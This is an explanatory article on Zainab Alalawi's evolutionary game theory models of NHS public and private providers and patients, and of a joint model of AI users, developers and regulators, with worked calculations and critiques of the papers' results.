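# Zainab Alalawi: evolutionary game models of healthcare and AI regulation

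## Alalawi's academic record and the method behind the models

Zainab Alalawi is a researcher in evolutionary game theory who completed a doctorate at Teesside University in north-east England in 2024. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread in a population when people copy the more successful ones more often. In most of Alalawi's published models, public healthcare providers, private providers and patients each decide whether to cooperate over treatment, in a system like Britain's National Health Service. A later model, written with ten other researchers, concerns the users, developers and regulators of AI systems. This small body of work consists of three healthcare papers, a thesis and the joint paper on AI regulation.

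### Publications, doctorate and funding

*Pathways to Good Healthcare Services and Patient Satisfaction* (Alalawi, Han and colleagues, 2019) is the earliest publication and the main one on healthcare. It models a game between the two kinds of provider and the patients, then lets patients punish providers who refuse treatment. MIT Press published the eight-page paper on 29 July 2019 in the proceedings of that year's Artificial Life conference at Newcastle University, which scheduled a lightning talk on it for the same afternoon. That September, an extended abstract, *Modelling Cooperation in a Dynamic Healthcare System* (Alalawi, Han and colleagues, 2019), summarised the model and its results.

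In the October 2020 journal article *Toward Understanding the Interplay between Public and Private Healthcare Providers and Patients*, Alalawi, Zeng and Han turned to computer simulation to vary how often people change strategy at random and how much patient demand the providers can meet.

Teesside awarded the doctorate on 21 June 2024 for the thesis *A Pathway to Better Cooperation in the Healthcare Business Model Using Evolutionary Game Theory*. In the abstract, which does not discuss AI, Alalawi lists three contributions: a baseline healthcare model, an extension with punishment, and a study of provider populations that differ in size from the patient population. The baseline model and the punishment extension match the 2019 paper, and the study of population sizes matches the 2020 article, so the thesis appears to collect and extend the earlier work.

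The AI regulation model appeared in March 2024, three months before the award. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) lists its eleven authors alphabetically, with The Anh Han as corresponding author, so being listed first does not mean Alalawi led the work. The paper has since come out in the journal *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, and the entry *Zainab Alalawi* in a database of computer scientists dates it to 2026.

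Alalawi's two supervisors co-authored all three healthcare papers. Han, a professor of computer science, has been at Teesside since 2014 and works on the evolution of cooperation and on races between AI developers, according to Teesside University. Yifeng Zeng, also a professor, listed a Teesside address in 2019 and a Northumbria address by October 2020. Zeng's interests include intelligent agents and probabilistic graphical models (diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another), according to Northumbria University.

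In the main 2019 paper, Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge two grants, neither of which had healthcare economics as its stated subject. One is EP/S011609/1, from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. Zeng held it as a New Investigator Award, according to the acknowledgements in *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models* (2022). UKRI's project page, *Automation and Contemplation for Model Adaptation in Multiagent Interactions*, describes computer-game characters that adapt to human players and lists a robot assistant for elderly people as another possible use.

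Han received the other grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that funds research on AI risk. The institute's *Incentives for Safety Agreement Compliance in AI Race* (2023) lists the grant as $224,747 for using evolutionary game theory to find which incentives would keep competing developers to a safety agreement. Teesside University dates the project from November 2018 to July 2021, so Han was applying this method to AI policy more than five years before the joint paper on regulation.

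The public record contains no staff page or author biography for Alalawi and does not show what post, if any, Alalawi has held since the doctorate. The 17 papers in Rankless' index entry *Zainab Al Alawi* deal largely with infectious disease and are by a different person.

### From payoffs to long-run behaviour

All of Alalawi's published models divide the population into three groups. Each interaction involves one member of each group, and members copy only others in their own group. The approach comes from Encarnação, Santos and colleagues, who used it in *Paradigm shifts and the interplay between state, business and civil sectors* (2016) to study how governments, companies and citizens might move together to green policies. They noted that a more sophisticated model requires only a different payoff matrix. The 2019 healthcare paper keeps their method but replaces citizens with patients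 and changes the payoffs. The AI regulation paper changes the payoffs again. The payoffs are therefore most of what is original in Alalawi's models, and a critic of the results should examine them first.

A payoff is the number a player earns from one encounter, given everyone's strategies. Each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D), and the meaning of each strategy depends on the player's group. For example, a public provider cooperates by paying for treatment, and a patient cooperates by accepting it. Three players with two strategies each make eight combinations, from CCC to DDD, so a table of eight rows with three payoffs per row defines the game.

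Since a group may contain both cooperators and defectors, a player's prospects depend on which partners chance supplies. Let y be the share of cooperators among private providers and z the share among patients. A public provider who plays strategy X then earns on average:

f(X) = yz·P(X,C,C) + (1−y)z·P(X,D,C) + y(1−z)·P(X,C,D) + (1−y)(1−z)·P(X,D,D)

Here P(X,C,D) is the public provider's payoff when the private provider cooperates and the patient defects, and the other three terms follow the same notation. The formula doesn't include the share of cooperators among public providers, because public providers never interact with one another in the game.

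Copying comes next. At each time step a randomly chosen player A looks at another player B from the same group and switches to B's strategy with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi rule. The symbol β is the selection strength: how strongly payoff differences steer copying. At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever the payoffs, so copying is random. As β grows, A becomes almost certain to copy a more successful B and almost certain to ignore a less successful one. In between, people sometimes copy the wrong person. Alalawi and colleagues give the rule in this form in the AI regulation paper and count it among the method's advantages that nobody in the model has to be fully rational or fully informed. (The 2019 papers print an equivalent formula but swap the copier and the copied in one sentence, so anyone checking the algebra should start from the later version.)

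If players only copied each other, everyone in a group would eventually play the same strategy, and behaviour would stop changing. The models therefore include mutation. With a small probability μ, called the mutation rate, a player switches to a random strategy instead of copying. "Mutation" here refers to experiment or error, and "evolution" in this literature means a change in behaviour rather than births and deaths.

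If mutation is rare enough, a new strategy either dies out or takes over its whole group before the next one appears. The groups therefore spend nearly all their time in states where everyone within a group uses the same strategy. Three groups of 100 people can contain 101 × 101 × 101 different mixtures of cooperators and defectors, or just over a million, but in only eight of these is every group uniform. The analysis needs only the probabilities of moving between those eight.

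### A takeover in a group of 100

Each of those chances is a fixation probability, the chance that a strategy takes over its whole population after one player introduces it. Suppose a population has 100 members, β is 0.1 (both values from the 2019 paper), and one member tries a new strategy whose payoff is 1 higher than the old one's.

When a holder of the old strategy looks at the innovator, the Fermi rule gives a copying probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.525. In the reverse case, where the innovator looks at someone with the old strategy, it is about 0.475. Both kinds of meeting are equally likely however many people have switched so far, since each needs one person of either kind. The number of innovators thus goes up and down like a gambler's winnings at a table with odds of 0.525 to 0.475 in the gambler's favour. The ratio of downward to upward steps is r = exp(−0.1), about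 0.905, and the general formula for the fixation probability reduces to a geometric series:

ρ = 1/(1 + r + r² + … + r⁹⁹) = (1 − r)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.095.

If there is no payoff difference, r equals 1, the series adds up to 100, and the probability is one in a hundred. A payoff disadvantage of 1 raises r to about 1.105 and the series total to roughly 209,000.

| Payoff advantage of the new strategy | Chance of copying it in one comparison | Chance that it takes over the population |
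|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| −1 | 0.475 | about 5 in a million |

A better strategy still fails to take over nine times out of ten, usually because its first few holders happen to switch back. But it is about 20,000 times as likely to take over as the worse one. Over the long run, a population that could move only between these two strategies would spend 99.995% of its time with the better one.

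So β = 0.1 looks like a faint preference in a single comparison but amounts to strong selection in a group of 100. In a group of ten, with the same β and payoff gap, the population would have the better strategy only about 71% of the time. A modest payoff gap can therefore produce a figure near 100% in one of these models, so such a figure is a poor measure of the gap's size.

The calculation is this simple only because the payoff gap stays at 1 however many members of the group have switched strategy. In most familiar games the gap would change, because members of one population play each other and the spread of a strategy changes the opponents everyone meets. For example, the first cheat among honest traders does well, but the hundredth mostly meets other cheats. In a three-population model, the partners come from the other two groups. While public providers are switching, the private providers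 and patients they meet stay the same, and under rare mutation each of those groups is uniform. The values of y and z in the payoff formula are then 0 or 1, three of its four terms vanish, and the gap between cooperating and defecting is the difference between two entries in the payoff table. A reader can therefore predict the favoured direction of each possible move between the eight combinations by comparing two entries.

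The last step combines the possible moves between the eight combinations. Each combination has three ways out, one for each group that might change its strategy. The probability of each is the fixation probability of the new strategy divided by three, because the mutation is equally likely to arise in any of the groups. The remaining probability is the chance of staying in the same combination. Solving the equations gives the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the populations spend in each combination in the long run. The starting point doesn't affect this distribution, because the populations eventually visit every combination. The 2019 papers report their results mainly in this form, and "cooperation" there usually means the share of time at CCC.

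### Replicator dynamics and agent-based simulation

The AI regulation paper also uses replicator dynamics, a set of equations for very large populations in which a strategy grows when it earns more than its population's average. With two strategies and a share x of cooperators, the equation for one group is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D),

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Luck has no part in it. If one person in a hundred holds a strategy with a constant advantage of 1, that strategy goes on to take over with certainty, whereas in the finite population it would usually die out. The equations can also show things that a list of eight uniform combinations leaves out, such as a lasting mixture of strategies or a path that circles without settling. The price is that the outcome may depend on the starting shares, so the modeller has to say where the populations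 begin.

An agent-based simulation follows individual players step by step on a computer instead of solving equations. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, presents simulation as a companion to the mathematics that allows study under a wider variety of conditions. Two of these conditions matter for Alalawi's work, and the 2020 article uses simulation to study both. Mutation can be frequent, in which case several groups change at once and the payoff gap no longer stays constant during a takeover. The groups can also differ in size, with few providers facing many patients. A simulation doesn't produce a general formula, only results for the parameter values the modeller chose, and the reasons for those results are harder to identify.

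Encarnação and colleagues checked how far the eight-combination shortcut can mislead by running the full dynamics numerically with their own payoffs, groups of 50, a mutation rate of 2% and β at 2.5. The groups shifted to cooperation in broadly the order that the shortcut predicted. The exception was a case in which the shortcut implied an endless cycle, but in the full dynamics the swings died down and cooperators and defectors coexisted in all three groups.

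## The healthcare models: public providers, private providers and patients

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients in Britain free of charge, but it buys some of that treatment from private companies. The question of whether it should continue to do so motivated the main 2019 paper. Alalawi and colleagues describe a dispute over this rising spending, which some critics see as a step towards privatising public healthcare rather than a way to give patients more choice.

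NHS spending with private providers has continued to rise, from £9.2 billion in 2018/19 to £12.4 billion in 2023/24, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department of Health and Social Care*. As a share of all health spending, the increase looks smaller, from 6.1% in 2013/14 to 6.8% in 2023/24, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services*. In The King's Fund's *New analysis reveals the extent of NHS reliance on the independent sector*, Siva Anandaciva, the health think tank's policy director, said it would make no sense to leave private beds empty when the NHS could buy the spare capacity, but he also pointed to a significant rise in the share of mental health inpatient care that the NHS outsources.

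### The payoffs

In the 2019 model, a public provider cooperates by offering treatment at taxpayers' expense and defects by refusing to pay for it. A private provider cooperates by offering treatment, which either the public provider or the patient pays for, and defects by refusing to offer it. A patient cooperates by accepting treatment and defects by rejecting it and looking for an alternative, mostly overseas.

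Six quantities determine the payoffs. A provider whose patient accepts treatment earns a reputation benefit, b_R, and the patient gets a health benefit, b_P. If both providers cooperate, the patient's benefit grows by a fraction ε. The costs are c_I for a provider's investment, c_T for the treatment and c_M for the private provider's management.

| Public, private, patient | What happens | Public provider | Private provider | Patient |
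|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | Both providers offer treatment and the patient accepts | b_R − c_I − c_T | b_R − c_I − c_M | b_P + εb_P |
| CCD | Both offer, the patient rejects | −c_I | −c_I | 0 |
| CDC | Only the public provider offers, the patient accepts | b_R − c_I − c_T | 0 | b_P |
| CDD | Only the public provider offers, the patient rejects | −c_I | 0 | 0 |
| DCC | Only the private provider offers, the patient accepts and pays | 0 | b_R − c_I − c_M | b_P − c_T |
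| DCD | Only the private provider offers, the patient rejects | 0 | −c_I | 0 |
| DDC | Neither offers, the patient pays for treatment elsewhere | 0 | 0 | −c_T |
| DDD | Nobody offers or accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table strangely omits the private provider's income from selling healthcare. Alalawi and colleagues explain that at CCC the public provider pays c_T to the private provider for the treatment, but the private provider's payoff contains only its reputation benefit and its costs.

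Another oddity is that the public provider earns the same at CCC as at CDC, so it makes no difference to the public provider whether the private one cooperates. When the public provider is paying, a private partner adds only the fraction ε of the patient's benefit. The model can therefore show when each group cooperates, but not whether the NHS does better with or without private suppliers.

### Why mutual refusal lasts

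In their main results, Alalawi and colleagues set every cost to 1 and ε to 0.2. A provider then earns b_R − 2 at full cooperation and nothing by refusing, so it gains from full cooperation only if its reputation benefit, b_R, exceeds 2.

Even above that threshold, mutual refusal (DDD) is hard to leave because anyone who switches alone loses 1. A provider who starts offering treatment invests for patients who don't come, and a patient who starts seeking treatment pays for it and gets no health benefit. Such a switch has only about a five in a million chance of taking over, so the three groups can stay at mutual refusal for a very long time even when everyone would earn more at full cooperation.

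The best way out begins with the public providers. Once they offer treatment, patients gain b_P by accepting it. If the private providers move first, patients have to pay for treatment themselves and gain only b_P − 1. This fits the authors' view that the public sector is the main agent able to lead and change how the other two groups behave.

At a reputation benefit of 2, they found that the populations spend about 99% of their time at mutual refusal. This is exactly the threshold at which providers who face willing patients earn the same whether they treat or refuse. They therefore have no payoff incentive to keep cooperating and can drift away from it by chance, whereas any switch away from mutual refusal carries a penalty of 1.

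### Letting patients punish

In the extended model, a patient can pay a cost u to make a provider who refused treatment lose v. Alalawi and colleagues have complaints of clinical negligence in mind, with u standing for costs such as legal fees. They use u = 0.5 and v = 1.5. (The paper's parameter table swaps the two descriptions, but its text and payoffs agree with this reading.)

A provider facing willing patients still earns b_R − 2 by cooperating, but refusing now earns −1.5 instead of zero. The threshold for the reputation benefit drops from 2 to 0.5. Between those two values a provider cooperates at a loss, because refusing would cost it more. Subtracting the payoff for defecting from the payoff for cooperating shows what punishment changes for each group:

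| Gain from cooperating instead of defecting | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Either provider, when patients accept | b_R − 2 | b_R − 0.5 |
| Either provider, when patients reject | −1 | −1 |
| Patient, when both providers offer | 1.2b_P | 1.2b_P |
| Patient, when only the public provider offers | b_P | b_P − 0.5 |
| Patient, when only the private provider offers | b_P − 1 | b_P − 1.5 |
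| Patient, when neither offers | −1 | −2 |

Alalawi and colleagues report that, with punishment, the populations spend at least 79.6% of their time at full cooperation if the patient's benefit is above 1. Solving the model with these payoffs and a reputation benefit of 2 gives 79.6% when the patient's benefit is exactly 1 and more than 99.9% when it is 2.

The paper's abstract calls punishment "very costly considering the small improvement in cooperation", which is surprising after a jump from almost nothing to 80% or more. The size of the improvement depends on the parameter values. At a reputation benefit of 3, providers with willing patients already gain from cooperating, and punishment added only about 1%. Alalawi and colleagues also drew 10,000 random sets of values, with each benefit between 0.5 and 5, and describe the average outcomes of the two models as close. Two thirds of that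 range for the reputation benefit lies above the old threshold of 2, where providers don't need the threat of punishment. The patient's cost of punishing ranged up to 3 in the same samples, which would put many patients off seeking treatment. In their September 2019 extended abstract, by contrast, they call the increase significant where both benefits exceed 1.

Punishment can even reduce cooperation. With a reputation benefit of 3 and a patient's benefit of 1, the payoffs imply full cooperation about 88% of the time without punishment and about 80% with it. This is because patients who accept treatment while some provider still refuses it now also lose payoff by punishing (last three rows of the second table), so they are slower to start accepting treatment when the groups begin to leave mutual refusal. The paper's general statement that full cooperation does better with punishment therefore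 has exceptions.

The "very costly" part of the verdict is harder to support. Patients pay to punish only when they accept treatment and a provider refuses it, which cannot happen when everyone cooperates or when everyone refuses. When mutation is rare, the populations are nearly always in one of those two states, so actual spending on punishment would be tiny. The main drawback of punishment in this model is its deterrent effect on patients.

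Patients in the model have only two strategies, and neither lets them accept treatment while leaving the complaints to others, so every patient who accepts treatment automatically punishes every provider who refuses. In practice, a claimant bears the trouble and expense of a negligence claim, while any improvement in the provider's conduct also benefits later patients, so each patient has a reason to wait for someone else to act. Adding a third strategy, accepting without punishing, would bring this problem into the model. At full cooperation it would earn the same as accepting and punishing, so the punishers could die out by chance. Providers with a reputation benefit below 2 could then go back to refusing.

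### Simulations with more frequent mutation

In the 2020 article, Alalawi and colleagues returned to the basic model without punishment. They began with 100 agents in each population and gave each agent a random strategy. At every step, the program picked a population at random and then one of its members to mutate or consider copying another agent. Runs lasted at least 40,000 generations. They averaged the last 100 steps of each run, then averaged the results over 50 runs for each set of parameter values.

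With a mutation rate of one in 10,000, all three groups cooperated most when both benefits were large. At a reputation benefit of 6, they quickly reached full cooperation, even if patients gained little. When the reputation benefit was small, everyone ended up defecting.

These results can depend on where the groups start, unlike the long-run shares of time in the 2019 paper. At this mutation rate, a strategy with a disadvantage of 1 would be expected to take over a group only after billions of individual updates, so runs of tens of thousands of generations mostly show where the groups settle when about half of each group starts out cooperating.

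In an intermediate case, with a reputation benefit of 1 and a patient's benefit of 3, most patients accepted treatment. Public providers gave up cooperating, but private providers kept some of it going. Alalawi and colleagues take this as a sign that private providers are more willing to cooperate at low benefits. The payoffs don't support that reading. When every cost is 1, cooperating instead of defecting brings either kind of provider the same average gain,

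z(b_R − 1) − 1,

where z is the share of patients who accept. At b_R = 1 the first term vanishes, and both kinds of provider lose exactly 1 by cooperating, whatever the patients do. The difference between them must come from chance or from some detail of the program that the published payoffs don't include.

The authors then raised the mutation rate to about 3%, 10% and 32%. Cooperation fell where it had been common and rose where it had been rare. The share of encounters in which all three players cooperate moved towards 1/8, whatever the benefits. An agent who picks a strategy at random cooperates half the time. If half of each group cooperates independently of the other two groups, all eight combinations of strategies are equally likely, so a random encounter brings together three cooperators with probability 1/8.

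Copying still has a small effect at these rates. At a mutation rate of 32%, a steady payoff advantage of 1 for cooperators would raise their share of a group from 50% to only about 53%. Alalawi and colleagues say that frequent mutation enables cooperation to emerge in more difficult conditions. It does so by making people ignore their payoffs, and it produces just as many encounters in which a provider offers treatment to a patient who rejects it, so a health service could hardly use it to improve cooperation.

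### Do fewer providers mean fewer beds?

The other change in the 2020 article was meant to represent scarcity. The article calculated that England had one hospital bed for every 474 people, and cited winter waiting times and the COVID-19 pandemic as reasons to study limited capacity. It kept 100 patients but reduced each provider population to 10 agents, and then to 5. Patients cooperated less when there were fewer providers, and the article concluded that a shortage of capacity worsens the cooperation problem and calls for extra support such as incentives.

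The simulation does not limit how many patients can be treated. Payoffs depend on the share of providers who cooperate, so five cooperators out of ten have the same effect on a patient as fifty out of a hundred. Every encounter joins one patient with one public and one private provider, and no patient has to wait because others came first. To represent scarce beds, the model would have to lower each patient's chance of treatment as more patients accept. If ten cooperating providers could each treat one patient and 100 patients wanted treatment, each patient would have a one in ten chance of getting the health benefit. In their 2019 extended abstract, Alalawi and colleagues listed waiting time as a factor to add later, which would have been a more direct way to study shortage.

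Chance matters more in a smaller population. A strategy with a constant disadvantage of 1 almost never takes over a group of 100, but it takes over a group of ten about 6% of the time and a group of five about 16% of the time. Small provider groups therefore drop profitable cooperation, and take up unprofitable cooperation, far more often than large ones. They also change faster, because the program picks a population before it picks a member, so each provider in a group of ten gets ten times as many chances to change strategy as each of the 100 patients.

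Patients in these runs therefore face providers who behave more erratically, which could explain why they accept treatment less often even without any shortage. This erratic behaviour could also explain why private providers again cooperate at low benefits, although it should affect public providers in the same way. Patients tended to reject treatment when their health benefit was between 0.1 and 1, but accepted it more readily when the benefit was above or below that range. The greater acceptance below 0.1 has no obvious explanation and looks like an accident of the simulation, since a larger health benefit never makes accepting less attractive in the payoff table.

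A fairer test would keep the payoffs and group sizes fixed and vary only the number of patients a provider can treat. The authors assumed that public and private providers had equal capacities, and planned to give them different ones in further work.

### The thesis and the missing data

In the abstract of the 2024 thesis, Alalawi reports that defection predominates among healthcare providers in most settings, and that cooperation prevails once patients can punish and gain enough from treatment. The strength of the first finding depends on which settings are counted. Without punishment, the outcome depends largely on whether the reputation benefit is above or below 2, that is, whether a good reputation is worth more to a provider than its investment and running costs combined. Alalawi's published models treat that benefit as a free parameter, with no estimate of its real size.

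The thesis abstract also contains two statements about capacity that are hard to reconcile. The first is that patient cooperation becomes difficult to achieve when public and private capacity falls below what patients demand or expect. The second is that patients are likely to lose interest and cooperate less when providers effectively meet their demands. Both could be true if cooperation peaked somewhere in between, but the abstract describes no such peak. The conflict would also disappear if a "not" had been left out of the second statement. The first statement matches the 2020 article and has the same weakness, which is that group size is a poor proxy for capacity.

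None of these results has been tested against real healthcare data. In the 2019 paper, Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated their models against such data or compared them with other techniques, and they leave validation to future work. They suggest hip replacements as a realistic case and name two possible data sources, the health outcomes that NHS patients report after surgery and the records of the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers in England. In the 2020 article, they still describe using these sources as future work. The thesis abstract mentions mathematical analysis and simulations but no comparison with data. Patient-reported outcomes might help to estimate b_P. The reputation benefit would be harder to measure, because it would require measuring a provider's reputation on the same scale as its spending.

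## The AI regulation model: users, developers and regulators

The AI regulation paper began at a workshop on modelling AI governance, which Han organised at Teesside on 12–14 March 2024. Teesside University lists eleven participants, the same eleven people who wrote the paper. A Future of Life Institute grant that started on 1 December 2023 paid for the workshop, according to Teesside University's *Future of Life Institute grant "AI Governance Modelling Workshop"*. Alalawi and colleagues posted the preprint on the workshop's last day. *Applied Mathematics and Computation* accepted the paper on 5 July 2025 and published it online ten days later, then in volume 508, dated January 2026. The journal abstract reports the same two main results as the preprint.

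The model assumes that regulators have interests of their own. For example, a government may hand enforcement to private audit firms, and a firm can save money by checking less thoroughly. The model therefore includes a population of regulators who copy their most successful peers. This design fits a market of competing auditors better than a country with a single national agency.

### What carries over from healthcare

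The design is close to that of the 2019 healthcare paper. Both models have three groups of 100 with two strategies each, and both use a selection strength of 0.1. Alalawi and colleagues divide each fixation probability by three, citing both the healthcare paper and Encarnação and colleagues for this step.

The AI regulation model also keeps costly punishment from the healthcare model. A regulator gives up 0.5 to make a developer lose 1.5, the same values that applied when a patient punished a provider. The two papers swap the letters u and v, so anyone comparing them should go by the descriptions. In 2019, Alalawi and colleagues had named institutional punishment, where an authority punishes instead of the injured party, as future work.

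Unlike the patient, who paid only when a provider refused treatment, the regulator pays for monitoring even if every developer behaves well. When all developers comply, a regulator who stops monitoring saves money and loses nothing unless users react. Most of the paper's results follow from this incentive to stop monitoring.

### The payoffs

A user cooperates by trusting an AI system, which in this model means adopting it, and defects by not adopting it. A developer, called a "creator" in the paper, cooperates by complying with the safety rules and defects by violating them to reach the market sooner. A regulator cooperates by monitoring developers and enforcing the rules, and defects by doing neither, to avoid the cost.

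In the main numerical examples, adoption of a safe system is worth 4 to the user, 4 in sales to the developer and 4 in funding to the regulator. Compliance costs the developer 0.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 for punishing a violator, who pays a fine of 1.5.

| User | Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
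| Trusts | Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Trusts | Complies | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Trusts | Violates | Enforces | 4 × risk factor | 2.5 | 3 |
| Trusts | Violates | Doesn't enforce | 4 × risk factor | 4 | 4 |
| Doesn't trust | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't trust | Complies | Doesn't enforce | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Doesn't trust | Violates | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
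| Doesn't trust | Violates | Doesn't enforce | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risk factor is the fraction of the normal benefit that a user gets from unsafe AI. It can be as high as 1, and a negative value means that unsafe AI does the user net harm. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) replays this game with language models as the players and uses risk factors of 0.2 and −0.1. The normal benefit is 4, so adopting an unsafe system brings the user 0.8 or −0.4.

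In this table, a user who does not adopt AI gets a payoff of zero, however recklessly developers behave. The model therefore leaves out harm to bystanders, which is a large part of the case for regulating AI.

### Regulators without incentives

In the baseline version, the regulator always gets a lower payoff from enforcing than from not enforcing. It receives funding whenever a user adopts, whether or not it enforces, so the funding doesn't affect its choice. When all users trust, enforcing lowers its payoff by 0.5 if developers comply and by 1 if they violate. A larger fine would not change this, because the regulator doesn't receive the fine.

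Once regulators stop enforcing, a developer saves 0.5 by violating the regulations, so users have only unsafe AI to choose from. They adopt it if the risk factor is positive and avoid it if it is negative.

At a risk factor of −0.1, users in the model gain on average from adopting AI as long as more than one developer in eleven complies. Without enforcement, however, developers stop complying altogether.

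### Rewards for catching violators

The second version adds a government that rewards regulators for each violator they catch. Suppose the reward is 2, which leaves 1.5 after the cost of punishing. If all users trust, y is the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce, then

gain from enforcing = −0.5 + 1.5(1 − y)

gain from complying = −0.5 + 1.5z.

Regulators do better by enforcing when fewer than two thirds of developers comply, and developers do better by complying when more than a third of regulators enforce. These conditions produce a cycle. When violations are widespread, regulators start enforcing, which leads developers to comply. Regulators then find few violators to catch and stop enforcing, and developers start violating the rules again.

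If users' trust is held fixed, the model becomes the inspection game, a standard model of police and potential criminals. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, show that in very large populations the average crime rate over a cycle depends on the inspectors' costs and rewards, not the penalty. Here, on average, two thirds of developers comply and one third of regulators enforce. Doubling the fine to 3 would halve enforcement but leave compliance unchanged, because a smaller risk of a bigger fine deters developers just as well. Doubling the regulator's net reward would raise average compliance to five sixths.

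That conclusion about fines is weaker in finite populations. With a risk factor of 0.2, developers comply about 66% of the time under the eight-combination method, and doubling either the fine or the net reward raises this to about 73%. In their own simulations of 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, Ishikawa and Fontanari found that very large penalties almost eradicated crime. This evidence doesn't justify telling a government that fines don't matter.

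The choice of method matters even more when unsafe AI is harmful. Alalawi and colleagues report that in finite populations no trust evolves if the risk factor is negative. Solving the model with a risk factor of −0.1 and the reward of 2 supports this, as the populations spend about 91% of their time with no trust, no compliance and no enforcement. Users abandon AI during a period when developers break the rules, and then neither developers nor regulators have a reason to improve.

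The equations for very large populations give more favourable results if nearly all users trust at the start. Some developers then always comply, and the average user gains 4 × (2/3 + risk factor/3) over a full cycle. This is positive for any risk factor above −2, so trust can survive even if unsafe AI does more harm than safe AI does good. The abstract's condition that AI must be "not too risky" therefore does not correspond to a single threshold.

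### Three slips in the preprint

The preprint describes this cycling as a "stable limit cycle", which normally means an isolated loop that nearby paths spiral into. Masuda (2013) notes in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* that a mixed equilibrium in a two-population game of this kind is either a saddle, which most paths leave, or a neutral point surrounded by closed orbits. The reward version with full trust has closed orbits, nested inside one another. The starting shares determine which orbit the populations follow, so the size of the swings depends partly on where the populations began, and a disturbance can change it permanently.

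The preprint's second error is to call the combination of trusting users, compliant developers and non-enforcing regulators stable when the risk factor is negative and the fine exceeds the compliance cost. It is unstable because, in the payoff table, a developer who stops complying raises their payoff from 3.5 to 4, with no regulator to impose the fine. The preprint correctly finds the same combination unstable for positive risk factors, and the sign of the risk factor doesn't affect the developer's choice.

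The third is in the formula for the equilibrium where all three groups are mixed. The share of regulators who enforce should be

(compliance cost × net reward) / (fine × enforcement cost × (1 − risk factor)),

but the preprint omits the enforcement cost from the denominator. At a risk factor of −0.1 and with the other values above, the correct share is 91%, while the printed formula gives 45%. The preprint also says that this equilibrium requires a reward smaller than the cost of punishing. It needs a larger one, since otherwise no regulator would gain by enforcing. The practical damage is small, because the equilibrium is unstable and the populations would move away from it anyway.

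None of these slips affects the paper's main results, which rest on the payoff differences and the simulations.

### Users who look at the regulator first

In the third version, each regulator has a public reputation, and users choose between no trust and conditional trust, which means adopting an AI system only if the regulator is known to enforce the rules. A regulator who stops enforcing now loses the users and, as a result, the funding.

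| Gain from enforcing, when all users trust | All developers comply | All developers violate |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | −0.5 | −1 |
| Reward of 2 per violator caught | −0.5 | 1 |
| Conditional trust, enforcement cost 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Conditional trust, enforcement cost 5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The first column shows why conditional trust succeeds where rewards fail. Once developers follow the rules, a reward for catching violators no longer keeps regulators working, but the threat of losing users does.

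Alalawi and colleagues omit the stability analysis for this version, saying it resembles the previous one, but the two versions differ on whether full cooperation (universal trust, compliance and enforcement) can be stable. It is never stable with rewards alone, but with conditional trust it is stable whenever the fine exceeds the compliance cost and the regulator's funding exceeds the enforcement cost.

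At an enforcement cost of 0.5 and with no reward, the populations spend more than 99.9% of the time at full cooperation under the eight-combination method. They can reach it easily because a conditional truster who meets a lax regulator doesn't adopt, and so earns zero, the same as someone who never trusts. Conditional trust can therefore spread by chance among users even when no regulator enforces. Once it has spread, a regulator gains 3 by enforcing, and developers then gain 1 by complying.

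In very large populations, however, a bad start can be permanent. If no regulators enforce the rules, no developers comply, and fewer than one in seven users trust conditionally, a regulator who starts enforcing attracts too little funding to cover the costs.

In the paper's other example, the enforcement cost is 5, more than the funding of 4, so full cooperation is no longer stable. Adding a reward for catching violators can bring back some enforcement, but only in cycles, because the reward again vanishes when everyone complies. If unsafe AI is still mildly useful, conditional trust even makes users worse off, because they give up a benefit of 0.8 when no regulator will vouch for the product. The model switches between success and failure where the enforcement cost equals the funding, so its advice depends on which is larger, and nobody has yet compared the two using real figures.

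### From the model to policy

Alalawi and colleagues draw two main lessons: expensive regulation is an obstacle to trust, and users need help telling which AI systems have been effectively regulated. They observe that testing frontier models takes computing hardware and scarce experts, for which public bodies must compete with developers. They propose that governments build capacity to assess large AI systems, citing the UK's AI Safety Institute (as it was then called), and subsidise organisations that show promise in making regulation more effective. They also want governments to tell users which regulators' methods are reliable. A public register of models would help users match evaluations to systems, and evaluators could announce their tests in advance.

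The model supports subsidies for regulators, but only for those who actually enforce the rules. If enforcement costs 5 and funding is 4, a subsidy of more than 1 to these regulators makes full cooperation stable. A subsidy for all regulators would raise the payoffs for enforcing and not enforcing equally, so it would not change the incentive to enforce. The government would therefore need the same information about regulators that users need.

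Other recommendations, such as monitoring large training runs and coordinating internationally, come from the wider policy literature and are not represented in the model's payoffs. The authors also conclude that regulators must be good at identifying violators, but the model cannot test this because it assumes that a regulator who enforces the rules catches every violator.

Conditional trust assumes that reputations are accurate and free to consult. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the 2024 work left open how users would get this information. Accuracy is the lesser concern. Suppose the public record is wrong about a regulator with probability q, whether or not that regulator enforces. At full cooperation, the gain from enforcing becomes 4(1 − 2q) − 0.5, which stays positive until the record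 is wrong about 44% of the time. That threshold falls to 12.5% if the cost of enforcement rises from 0.5 to 3.

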